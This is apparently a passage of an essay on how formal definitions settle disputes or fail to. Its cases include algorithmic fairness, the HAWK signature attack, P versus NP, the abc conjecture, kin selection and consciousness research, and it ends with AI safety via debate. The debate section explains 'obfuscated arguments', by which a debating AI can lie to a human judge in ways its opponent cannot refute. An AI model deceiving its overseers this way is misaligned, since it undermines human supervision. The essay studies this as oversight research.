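In a hypothetical example, the predictive value is 0.7 and the false negative rate is 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but half of one group reoffends and a fifth of the other does.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk (70%) | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone labelled high risk, if 70% of them reoffend | 500 | 200 |
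| People labelled high risk who don't reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone who doesn't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 150/500 = 0.30 | 60/800 = 0.075 |

A person who won't reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label in the first group as in the second, although the label is equally reliable in both. The designers can't remove this difference while keeping the other two quantities equal, unless the base rates are equal or the program produces no false positives. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan made the same observation independently at about the same time, as Chouldechova acknowledged.

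In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and the false negative rates were 28% and 48%, respectively. Putting these figures into the identity gives predictive values of about 62% and 59%. So ProPublica was right that the error rates differed widely, and Northpointe was right that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at nearly the same rate in both groups.

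People who knew the identity could stop arguing about whose statistics were correct. ProPublica's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* reported that the disparity follows from the test's design. It still called the disparity "bias", whereas Chouldechova wrote that a score with equal predictive values was free of "predictive bias". Once these two meanings of "bias" were separated, this was no longer a disagreement about the program.

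The moral disagreement remained. Designers can choose which inequality to accept, but no theorem determines which is worse. With a predictive value of 60% in both groups, for example, they could set both false positive rates to 30%, but the program would then miss about 57% of Black reoffenders and 30% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2016) wrote in the Washington Post that "a subtle ethical question" was at the centre of the dispute, and Chouldechova called fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

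Her analysis does make the moral question more definite. If a high-risk label adds a year to someone's detention, the difference of 22 percentage points in false positive rates means that Black defendants who wouldn't reoffend spend an average of 2.6 months longer there than white defendants who wouldn't reoffend. If the label instead leads to extra help, the same difference could benefit them. She also found that differences in false positive rates persisted among people charged with minor offences who had similar numbers of previous convictions or arrests, so equalising the overall rates might still leave large gaps within such groups.

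Whether the base rates are accurate is a separate factual question, and the identity is true either way. The rates come from records of new charges, so they could be misleading if police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct.

Chouldechova's paper came out five months after ProPublica's article. She could work quickly because ProPublica had published its data and each side had stated its claim as a number that someone else could calculate.

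### Cryptography: security as a game

Cryptographers argue about whether particular schemes are secure, and people can mean different things by that. A scheme might stop an eavesdropper from recovering a whole message but still reveal whether it was "yes" or "no". In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali gave encryption a precise definition of security, which cryptographers now usually present as a game:

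1. A challenger creates the keys and gives the adversary the public one, which anyone can use to encrypt messages.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it and sends the result.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

The adversary's advantage is |P(correct guess) − ½|. The scheme is secure if no adversary with a realistic amount of computing time has more than a negligible advantage.

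A scheme that always turns the same message into the same code fails this test, even if nobody can decode a message directly. The adversary can choose "yes" and "no" as the two messages, encrypt both with the public key, and see which result matches the code it was given, so it wins every time. Encryption therefore needs some randomness to pass. Someone could still call the old scheme secure because nobody can read a full message, but there would be nothing left to dispute about what the scheme does.

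Cryptographers can then prove that anyone who wins the game could also solve a mathematical problem that seems too hard to solve. Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, in a series of papers that began with "Another Look at 'Provable Security'", objected that such proofs can rest on the wrong definition. For example, an attacker who works out a device's key by timing its calculations isn't playing the game above, so a proof about the game doesn't rule out that attack. This is the problem of the bridge assumption again, because a theorem about a game applies to a real system only if the game includes what real attackers can do.

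Checking proofs by computer doesn't solve this problem. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that if someone translates a theorem wrongly into the proof-checking language Lean, the software may verify a different theorem from the one intended. He thinks Lean has a good track record, but people still have to compare the formal statement with what they meant.

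### How reviewers missed the weakness in HAWK

Public competitions give cryptographers a reason to look for mistakes of every kind. The US standards agency NIST publishes the competing designs and invites anyone to attack them over several rounds. This structured critique has worked on a large scale. During an earlier competition, researchers showed that several proposals were insecure, including SIKE, which they could break in an hour on a laptop.

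HAWK was a candidate in a later competition for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers. Its designers introduced it in 2022. Its security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker who sees a disguised lattice has to work out how it relates to the original. HAWK reached the third round in May 2026, after two years of expert review.

Saarinen (2026) observes in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that the proofs for the HAWK signature scheme became more rigorous over time while the assumptions behind them became less clean. HAWK's designers introduced a special game for their proof that nobody could forge a signature, and later had to change its rules so that more known symmetries of the lattice counted as trivial. When NIST advanced HAWK in May, it asked for more analysis of the security assumptions, so reviewers knew what to examine.

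Two papers challenged HAWK's security that summer, before anyone published a working attack, but only the first challenge held up:

- Dao (2026), in *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK*, disproved a claim that HAWK had certain extra protections beyond resistance to forgery. The games that define these protections let an adversary register a public key of its own choosing, but HAWK's software hardly checked whether a key was valid.
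- Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, described a method that would recover the secret key quickly if four unproven assumptions about numbers were true. They said they weren't claiming to have broken HAWK, because they hadn't tested the assumptions.

Saarinen spent two days testing Nelson and colleagues' method with the help of AI models. The method succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts on a toy version of size 8, and in none of 51 at size 16. A quantity that was supposed to grow slowly had become about 360 times larger, and he traced the failure to the fourth assumption. Cong Ling, one of the method's inventors, later acknowledged on NIST's public forum that one of the assumptions was invalid. The refutation came ten days after publication.

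The attack that ended HAWK's candidacy came on 28 July. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with it wasn't an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management. Earlier work had proved that an attacker could exploit a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether finding one was feasible. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible before another worked out how to use it.

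For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of finding a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but the designers would have had to double the key size to restore the original security, which would have made HAWK much less appealing. A cryptographer independently confirmed the attack within about five hours of the public announcement, and the designers withdrew HAWK after about seventeen hours (Qtonic Quantum, 2026). Anthropic had shown them the attack in June, so they had taken longer than seventeen hours to consider it.

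The attack showed that recovering a HAWK key was easier than the designers had assumed. It didn't refute HAWK's proofs, which established only that forging signatures was hard if certain lattice problems were hard. According to Saarinen, the HAWK team already knew most of the attack's ingredients. A field with precise definitions, referees and public rewards for finding mistakes had therefore overlooked this one for more than three years, which makes Omohundro's sixteen years look less extraordinary.

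Nobody needed to argue about whether the weakness in HAWK was real, because anyone could run the attack and see whether it produced a working key. Anthropic's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, was much harder to confirm because the attack requires far too many encrypted messages for anyone to carry out. Mythos found it in about a week, and two researchers then took nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Most arguments about future AI systems are more like the AES result, because nobody can run those systems yet.

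### Complexity theory: a claimed proof on the blogs

Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the P versus NP problem with the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can check the 44,850 pairs in a proposed group almost instantly, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the possibilities. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most researchers believe the two classes are different, but nobody has proved it.

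In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at HP Labs, privately sent colleagues a long paper that claimed to prove P ≠ NP, and someone leaked it on 7 August. Aaronson, in *Putting my money where my mouth isn’t*, found the paper well written and thought it might introduce new ideas even if the proof failed. He was so confident the proof would fail that he offered Deolalikar $200,000 of his own money if Deolalikar won the million-dollar prize for the problem.

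Deolalikar's argument concerned k-SAT, the task of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving k variables. He tried to show that the set of solutions can be too complicated for any fast algorithm to handle. Readers found three serious problems with the argument in about a week.

On 11 August, Lipton (2010) described a test he used on his own attempted proofs in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*. If a small change to a proof would make it prove something known to be false, the proof is wrong. A related problem, XORSAT, has conditions such as "an odd number of these three variables are true". Its solutions can look as complicated as those of k-SAT, but a computer can find them quickly with ordinary algebra. Deolalikar's argument seemed to show that XORSAT was hard as well.

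Ryan Williams generalized the objection. If a k-SAT problem has a solution, swapping the labels "true" and "false" on some of the variables can turn that solution into "false" for every variable. The set of solutions keeps its shape, but an algorithm that tries "false" everywhere now solves the problem at once. The shape of the set therefore can't be what makes a problem hard.

The next day Neil Immerman, an expert on the branch of logic that Deolalikar had used, identified another problem. Deolalikar had described fast algorithms in a logical language, but he had restricted it so much that it no longer covered all of P, so he could at most have shown that some fast algorithms fail. Lipton (2010) published Immerman's letter in *Fatal Flaws in Deolalikar's Proof?*, and readers noted that other specialists had independently found much the same fault.

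The mathematician Terence Tao then found the most basic error. Deolalikar had claimed that easy problems have sets of solutions that take relatively few parameters to describe, and that k-SAT doesn't. But he never defined this property precisely. A fast algorithm uses extra variables while it works, and a description of its results can include those variables or leave them out. Leaving them out can make the description more complicated, just as a solid with six faces can cast a shadow with eight sides. Deolalikar needed one version of the property for his claim about easy problems and the other for his claim about k-SAT.

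In a comment on Lipton and Regan's *The P≠NP “Proof” Is One Week Old* (2010), Tao wrote that a precise definition would have exposed the difficulty in Deolalikar's attempted proof much sooner, and that Deolalikar would probably have found it himself. An argument about AI that switches between two senses of "goal" has the same fault.

### Why the blog discussion worked

Deolalikar had coined a vague term and his critics were working in comment threads, two habits that people blame for slow progress in alignment. But P, NP and k-SAT had standard definitions, and critics could test an argument they didn't fully understand on problems like XORSAT, whose difficulty everyone agreed on.

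The paper also attracted readers with the right expertise. It combined logic, statistical physics and complexity theory, and few referees would have known all three. But the problem was famous and Deolalikar was an established researcher, so specialists in each area were willing to read the part they knew. Most claimed solutions don't get this attention. One commenter recalled several papers in refereed combinatorics journals that would have implied P = NP if they hadn't contained errors.

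*The Claimant, the Readers, and the Crowd* (Lipton and Regan, 2013) also describes how five researchers, including the Fields medallists Tao and Timothy Gowers, set up a wiki on the third day to collect the objections. Regan read the comment threads and summarised them. This mattered because good comments were easy to miss. On the first evening, after about forty minutes with the paper, Regan had posted a suspicion close to Immerman's objection. Nobody replied, and answers to other comments soon pushed it far down the page.

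Lipton and Regan, the hosts, also chose to stay out of an argument about whether the discussion should be happening at all, because people just below were still discussing the technical objections. Russell Impagliazzo, a leading complexity theorist, was distressed that people were spending so much time on a paper he didn't consider a serious attempt. An anonymous critic called the paper disrespectful and wanted a ten-page version with only the mathematics. Tao answered that without the discussion, dozens of experts would have wasted hours reading the paper separately. The forum argument about Krueger's footnote mixed questions of motive with questions of substance.

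The discussion convinced nearly everyone except Deolalikar. He removed the drafts from his website, wrote that he had fixed every problem, and said he was waiting to hear from a journal. Three years later he still hadn't retracted the claim. The other researchers could check the objections themselves, so they didn't need him to agree.

They had also done the easier job. Lipton and Regan remarked that it is easier to refute potential proofs than to build them, and they knew of no theorem that a dozen or more researchers had since obtained through open discussion on their blog. Their best attempt at something constructive was a 2012 debate about whether anyone could build a useful quantum computer. Gil Kalai argued that it was impossible, and Aram Harrow defended the majority view. Harrow and a colleague then wrote a paper showing that one of Kalai's conjectures failed in a particular case,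 and the physicist John Preskill wrote two papers on how to model errors in such machines. The 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky were as broad, but Ngo never got a definition of consequentialism precise enough for anyone to refute.

P versus NP remains open. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he didn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a person or a machine. A reader replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research, and that nobody can be so sure that this much research would fail to produce a proof.

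### What the four cases have in common

In each case, people could compare the formal claim with something outside the argument. Fisher had measurements of relatives, Chouldechova had court records, and HAWK's critics had a program they could run to see whether it recovered the key. Deolalikar's readers had problems that computers were known to solve quickly. Anyone could check Thornley's correction by looking up the axioms and seeing whether his example avoided the money pump. Turner's theorems about power-seeking also have precise definitions, but nobody can say which distribution of goals training will produce, so people who accept the mathematics can't check its application in a comparable way.

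People in these disputes also had little reason to reject the definitions. Fisher worked with the biometricians' own statistics. Chouldechova gave each side's idea of fairness its own symbol and didn't ask either side to give up its idea. By contrast, Dai resisted Christiano's definition of alignment because accepting it seemed to mean accepting Christiano's priorities too.

A public controversy, a competition or a famous problem also gave competent outsiders a reason to look for mistakes. An economist who knew about incomplete preferences in 2007 had no such reason to read a paper on self-improving machines. Yule's experience suggests that even outside scrutiny may not settle a dispute while the participants are personal enemies.

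Most of the results settled a narrower question than the original dispute. Fisher showed that Mendel's factors could produce smooth variation, but this didn't settle how often evolution proceeds by small steps. Chouldechova separated two measures of fairness, and courts still had to choose between them. Alignment researchers should probably expect the same of their own definitions. They could use them to find exactly where they disagree about training or values, but not to determine who is right.

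These cases also went well, so they can't show how often formal work succeeds. Number theorists have precise definitions and expert referees, yet some of them have disagreed for more than a decade about a claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

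## Disputes in other fields that formal work did not settle

Number theorists agree on what the abc conjecture means but disagree about whether Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University has proved it. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b and c is usually larger than c. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, and their product is 78. But for 5 + 27 = 32, the product is only 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. David Masser and Joseph Oesterlé conjectured in 1985 that c never exceeds the product by much, in the sense that for any ε > 0, c stays below some constant times the product to the power 1 + ε.

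### A proof in its author's own language

Mochizuki released his proof of the abc conjecture in August 2012 "without any fanfare", according to *easy as abc* (2022). His four papers develop what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, with terms such as "Hodge theater", "Frobenioid" and "prime-strip". Joshi (2024), who thinks he has completed the proof, calls the papers "quite opaque and labyrinthine". Workshops in 2015 and 2016 didn't get the proof accepted. In a blog post quoted in Slashdot's *titans of mathematics clash over epic proof of abc conjecture*, Frank Calegari explained that mathematicians were reluctant to say the argument had a problem because they couldn't point to a definite error.

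In March 2018 two number theorists, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, spent a week in Kyoto discussing the claimed proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix concluded that there was no proof, and explained why in *Why abc is still a conjecture* (Scholze and Stix, 2018).

In *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026), Mochizuki illustrates his basic idea by raising numbers to a power. Squaring respects multiplication, since (2 × 3)² = 2² × 3², but not addition, since (2 + 3)² isn't 2² + 3². He joins two copies of a number system by such a map, so that they share multiplication but not addition, and looks for a way to describe both copies at once. The map multiplies a quantity called the height by some large number N. If he can show that the height h and N × h differ by at most a small error C, then (N − 1) × h ≤ C, so h can't be very large. Such a bound would imply the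 abc conjecture.

The comparison between the two copies comes in Corollary 3.12 of the third paper, and this is the step that Scholze and Stix rejected. Let x be the quantity that needs a bound and d the quantity that is supposed to limit it. If a prime number in their formula is set to 5 and small errors are ignored, the inequality Mochizuki needs is

−x ≤ 1.5d − 2.5x

which gives x ≤ d. The 2.5 is the average of 1² and 2², and the bound depends on its being greater than 1. Scholze and Stix argued that the squares appear only because Mochizuki measures the two copies on different scales. On a single consistent scale the inequality is −x ≤ 1.5d − x, or 0 ≤ 1.5d, which is true but useless.

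Scholze and Stix thought Mochizuki's vocabulary helped hide the problem. He used "pilot object" both for concrete numbers and for an abstract marker that doesn't record how large those numbers are. His link between the copies matches the abstract markers, but the inequality is about the concrete numbers. An argument that changes the meaning of "goal" between its premise and its conclusion goes wrong in the same way. On the last day in Kyoto, Mochizuki answered that the mismatch disappears if one allows for some "blurring" in the theory. They replied that this would take so much blurring that the inequality would again be useless.

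### Each side's charge of misunderstanding

To make their objection readable, Scholze and Stix wrote a glossary that replaced Mochizuki's terms with much simpler ones. They admitted that the simplifications were radical. But they said he had accepted some and couldn't explain what was wrong with the rest, such as treating identical copies of an object as the same object. They also said he had agreed in Kyoto that they understood the substance of the theory. He has since blamed their objection on misunderstanding, and his *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (Mochizuki, 2025) has a long section on his critics' "mathematical misunderstandings".

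James Douglas Boyd, who interviewed Mochizuki at length, reported in a comment on Peter Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* that Mochizuki complains that Scholze and Stix reduced the theory to its basic set-up and left out its essential algorithms. Boyd still shares Scholze and Stix's concerns. He compares Mochizuki's use of separately labelled copies to splitting a faulty line of code between two computers so that neither displays an error message.

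Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) disagrees with both sides. He thinks Mochizuki never showed that the many different structures his proof compares exist, and that Scholze and Stix were wrong to conclude that they can't. According to Woit, Mochizuki and Scholze both reject Joshi's work.

Peer review didn't end the dispute. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021. He was its chief editor, though other people handled the papers. In *Latest on abc*, Woit called it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts publicly maintained that it was flawed. Scholze told *Nature* that his judgement hadn't changed.

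### What a proof-checker can settle

Mochizuki and his colleagues are translating the theory into Lean, the proof-checking language. In April 2026 they were at an early, "skeletal" part of the first of five stages, which covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12. He doesn't need Lean to convince himself, and values it mainly as a way to communicate. He writes that when he tells other mathematicians the disputed logic is simple, they feel insulted or don't believe him. They don't want to study the papers until they have some confidence in the proof, and he thinks they can't get that confidence without studying the papers. By his account, even friendly mathematicians who knew Lean well went through the same cycle until the code made the logic clear to them. He hasn't released the code to the public.

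His method is to reorganize the theory into "blackboxes", formal pieces that can be connected without examining their contents. Lean can confirm that Corollary 3.12 follows from what the boxes supply, but if one of them supplies the identification that Scholze and Stix dispute, the critics will object to that box.

Project LANA, an independent group in Japan, has worked on the theory at full scale since September 2024. In its July 2026 interim report, summarized in ZEN University's *“Project LANA” Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), the project says that many members still find the step to Corollary 3.12 unclear. They couldn't find a clear explanation of why two of its calculations are "tautologically equivalent". The project is suspending judgement on whether the gap is in the proof or in its members' understanding. Woit argues in *Various and Sundry* that the project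 found a precise gap where Scholze and Stix had said it was.

LANA's uncertainty fits a point the mathematician Timothy Chow made in a comment on Woit's earlier post. If Mochizuki's proof is correct, someone who understands both it and Lean can formalize it and end the controversy. But Lean can't be used to show that the proof is wrong, because Mochizuki could always blame a failed formalization on the people who attempted it. Only a disproof of the conjecture itself would refute him, and Chow doubted that anyone believes one exists.

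Scholze's own experience with Lean was quite different. In 2020 he asked Lean users to check his proof of a theorem because he wasn't completely sure it was right. He could explain the proof to them, and they finished in a year and a half.

The abc conjecture may now be settled without Mochizuki. On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had used the AI model Claude to prove it and several other famous conjectures (Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026)). So far he has shared 41 Lean files (Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026)). They state the results, with placeholders for the proofs. Alpöge says the proofs will be out soon. When he released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the teams behind Lean certified it the next day.

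Once the abc proof is out, Lean users should be able to check it just as directly. This will rule out a disproof of abc, the one thing that could have refuted Mochizuki, but it won't show whether he had a proof in 2012. As of 8 December 2026, most number theorists outside his circle don't accept his argument, he hasn't withdrawn it, and nobody has verified it in Lean.

### How far the parallel with alignment goes

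Mochizuki's case resembles theoretical alignment research in both its invented terms and its response to doubters. Mochizuki tells doubters to study his papers in detail, much as Yudkowsky told Ngo to work through dozens of exercises. A reader who does the work and still disagrees can then seem not to have done enough of it. In both cases, the people who understood the vocabulary best were mostly the author's colleagues.

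But outsiders have had much less trouble understanding alignment theory. MIRI's reviewers could find mistakes in its proofs, and Dewey could state MIRI's case while rejecting it. Thornley's critics accepted his mathematics within days.

The statement of the abc conjecture uses only standard terms, so other mathematicians can ignore Mochizuki's language and prove the conjecture in their own way, though they may still need new concepts. Alpöge wrote that he had searched for, and eventually found, "the right definition". Alignment researchers, by contrast, have no agreed statement of their problem that would let an outsider solve it without first choosing among their definitions.

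### Kin selection and group selection

Most biologists who study the evolution of altruism share a vocabulary, but they disagree about what it means that two accounts can give the same answer.

Natural selection should remove a gene that makes an animal help others at its own expense. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton showed how such a gene could spread if the help goes to relatives, who are likely to carry copies of it. His rule is that helping spreads when

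r × b > c

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number of extra offspring the recipients have, and r is the relatedness between them. For full siblings r is ½, so giving up one offspring is worthwhile if a sibling gains more than two.

The other account is that groups with many helpers grow faster than groups with few. George Price published an equation in 1970 that biologists use to compare the two:

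Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is an animal's value for some trait, w is its number of offspring, and a bar marks an average. The first term measures how strongly the trait is associated with having more offspring. The second measures how much offspring differ from their parents, and is zero if they inherit the trait exactly. The first term can be split into a part due to differences between groups and a part due to differences within them.

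Suppose there are two groups of ten animals each. Without help, each animal would have two offspring. Each helper gives up one offspring and provides benefits worth five offspring, shared equally among all ten members of its group, including itself.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers and non-helpers | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
| Offspring per helper | 5 | 2 |
| Offspring per non-helper | 6 | 3 |
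| Total offspring | 52 | 28 |
| Share of helpers, before and after | 80%, then 77% | 20%, then 14% |

The share of helpers falls in both groups. But the group with more helpers has many more offspring, so helpers' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 55% (44 out of 80).

In the group account, differences between groups raise the share of helpers by 9 percentage points and differences within groups lower it by 4, for a gain of 5. In the kin account, relatedness (r) is the share of helpers in the average helper's group minus the share in the average non-helper's group, or 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36. Then r × b − c = 0.36 × 5 − 1 = 0.8. Multiplying this by the variance of the trait (0.25) and dividing by the average number of offspring (4) gives 0.05, the same gain of 5 points.

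Many biologists conclude that kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent accounts, although some deny that this holds in general. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature*, in "The evolution of eusociality", that Hamilton's approach to kin selection works only under very restrictive assumptions and that ordinary models of natural selection make it unnecessary. In a 2011 reply in *Nature*, 137 signatories accused them of misunderstanding evolutionary theory and misrepresenting the evidence. The original paper's long mathematical appendix evidently persuaded few specialists.

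Part of this dispute was verbal. The philosopher Jonathan Birch pointed out in "Hamilton's Rule and Its Discontents" (2014) that biologists use "Hamilton's rule" for several different claims. If b and c are fixed benefits and costs, the rule can fail, for instance when two helpers together achieve more than twice as much as one. If b and c are statistical averages calculated from the whole population, the rule always holds. Nowak's side attacked the first version, while many defenders meant the second.

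After drawing this distinction, the biologists still disagreed about whether the general rule was useful. Critics said it can't predict anything, because b and c are calculated from the outcome it is supposed to explain. Defenders replied that thinking about relatedness had led biologists to successful predictions, for example about how ant colonies divide resources between male and female offspring.

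They also disagreed about causes. Suppose fast runners have more offspring, no animal's speed affects any other animal, and one herd happens to contain more fast runners. Price's equation will attribute part of the change to differences between herds, although no animal's herd affected how many offspring it had. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, has argued that two descriptions can therefore give the same numbers while only one describes the causes correctly. More algebra won't show which one. Biologists would have to find out how the animals affect one another, and then agree on what counts as a group-level cause.

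### Testing theories of consciousness

Consciousness researchers tried to settle a dispute between two theories by experiment. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. A mathematical quantity called Φ measures this. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Bernard Baars proposed this theory, and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed it into an account of the brain.

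Supporters of both theories helped design an adversarial collaboration and committed to predictions in advance. Researchers who favoured neither theory ran the experiments and published the results in *Nature* in 2025 as the Cogitate Consortium. They showed 256 people pictures of faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in some epilepsy patients, electrodes that surgeons had already implanted.

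| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers detect what a person is seeing? | At the back of the brain, with no need for the front | In the prefrontal cortex as well | The back carried the most information. The front carried the kind of picture, but little about details such as which way a face was turned |
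| How long does the activity last? | At the back, for as long as the picture is visible | At the front, in one burst when the picture appears and another when it vanishes | Some areas at the back stayed active. The front generally lacked the second burst |
| Which areas become synchronized? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture is visible | The front and the visual areas, briefly | The back showed no lasting synchrony. The front and the visual areas showed some |

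Each theory therefore got some predictions right and at least one important prediction wrong, but neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasized the results from the back of the brain, and suggested that too few electrodes were in the right places to detect the synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory suggested that people may not have noticed the moment a picture vanished, because nothing in their task depended on it.

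These may be good explanations, but the theorists offered them after seeing the results, and fixing the predictions in advance was meant to prevent that. They could do so because the predictions didn't follow from the theories alone. Nobody can calculate Φ for a human brain, so the claim that it is highest at the back is partly a guess about anatomy. If the prediction fails, the theory may still be right, because the error may lie in that guess.

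In September 2023, after the first results became public, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected that the press had treated it as a leading theory that had passed a test, although the experiment hadn't tested its central claims. They also thought these claims had absurd consequences, such as that an inactive grid of electronic components could be conscious. David Chalmers thought the theory had many problems but that calling it pseudoscience was out of all proportion to them.

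A mathematical result had already failed to settle that objection in 2014, when Scott Aaronson showed that, by the theory's own definition, some very simple networks would have more Φ than a human brain. Aaronson took this as a refutation, but Tononi accepted the result and concluded that such networks would be conscious. Since they agreed about the calculation, this looks like another bedrock dispute, over whether to trust the theory or the intuition that a network as simple as a grid isn't conscious.

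### Disputes about what can stand in for what

The mathematicians, biologists and neuroscientists all disagreed about whether one thing could fairly represent another. Scholze and Stix thought their simplified diagram kept everything that mattered in Mochizuki's construction, but Mochizuki disagreed. Biologists disputed whether a statistical average represents a cause, and consciousness researchers disputed whether a failed prediction about brain areas counted against the theory behind it. Calculations and experiments on the substitute did little to settle these disputes, because anyone who disliked the result could reject the substitution.

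Alignment researchers have the same difficulty with the theorems about power-seeking, which use randomly chosen reward functions in place of the goals that training produces. The argument about functional decision theory is more like the one about kin selection. Both sides can agree on how much money each kind of agent wins but still disagree about whether to assess the agent's procedure or its act. The participants in the AI-risk collaboration, like the consciousness researchers, found few questions whose answers would change their views much.

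Concern for reputation also made these disputes harder to settle. Mochizuki's career and his institute's reputation were at stake, and 137 biologists and 124 consciousness researchers signed public letters that would have been embarrassing to take back. Theoretical alignment researchers also have reputations to protect, and anyone can look up what they wrote on forums fifteen years ago. Still, some have changed their minds in public. Turner put a warning on his post about power-seeking, and Thornley narrowed his policy when a commenter found a flaw in it.

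Unlike the biologists and Tononi's critics, alignment researchers can increasingly build the systems that their theorems are supposed to describe, so they can train one and check how well the theorem applies to it. They would learn most if both sides agreed beforehand on which systems are a fair test and on what result would persuade them that the theorem doesn't apply. The consciousness researchers agreed on their predictions but left that last question open.

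## Attempts to bring formal definitions and refereeing into alignment research

Some alignment researchers have restated their ideas in the standard mathematics of another field so that specialists in that field can check them. Others have started a journal. The clearest example of what restatement achieves is debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

### Debate as a problem in complexity theory

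In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue about a question in front of a human judge, with a reward for the winner. They hoped people could judge these debates much as a novice at Go can see who won a game without being able to judge a champion's moves. The proposal depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

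To study debate mathematically, "AI Safety via Debate" replaces the judge with a fast computer program and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. The paper proves that debate could then answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

For example, suppose Alice claims there are seven prime numbers from 1 to 16. There are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13).

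1. Alice has to say how many are in each half. She correctly says four for 1–8, so she has to say three for 9–16, where there are two. Bob challenges that number.
2. She says there is one in 9–12 and two in 13–16. Bob challenges the two.
3. She says there is one in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16.
4. She says 15 is prime, and the judge finds that it is 3 × 5.

With a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. Irving and colleagues called such results "analogies only". The results also did not extend to processes that involve chance, because Alice could choose the random outcomes so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely.

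The theorem assumes that Bob has unlimited computing power, which hides a more serious problem. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called obfuscated arguments, which had come up in debates between people. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes, and Alice says x is prime. She splits this into ten claims, each saying that no divisor of x lies in a certain range. Both debaters know from a quick test that x isn't prime, so Bob knows at least one claim is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor x, and that would take far too long, so he loses even though he knows Alice is lying.

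### Debaters with limited computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required the honest debater to win with a realistic amount of computing. They represented human judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. Some of the most famous theorems about checking a powerful computer's work fail when the computer can consult an oracle, but debate still works because the debaters check each other.

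In the simplest debate method, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning.

The debate protocol also handles chance. Suppose Alice says that 75% of human raters would find a flaw in a certain study. She and Bob each choose a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, add the two, and drop any whole part. If the result is 0.75 or less, the debate continues as if the study were flawed. Neither can rig the result if the other chooses at random. If Bob thinks the 75% figure is wrong, he stops the debate and the judge asks real raters.

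This works only if small errors in human answers can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assumed that the probability of the final answer changes by less than K times the largest change in the probability of any human answer. The number of judgements needed grows with K². Even if K were 1, the judge would need millions of ratings of the disputed step with the figures in their published protocol.

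Their method avoids obfuscated arguments, but it requires Alice to write out a complete argument that people could in principle check from beginning to end. In the 2018 version, she only had to defend the branch that Bob challenged.

### Stable arguments

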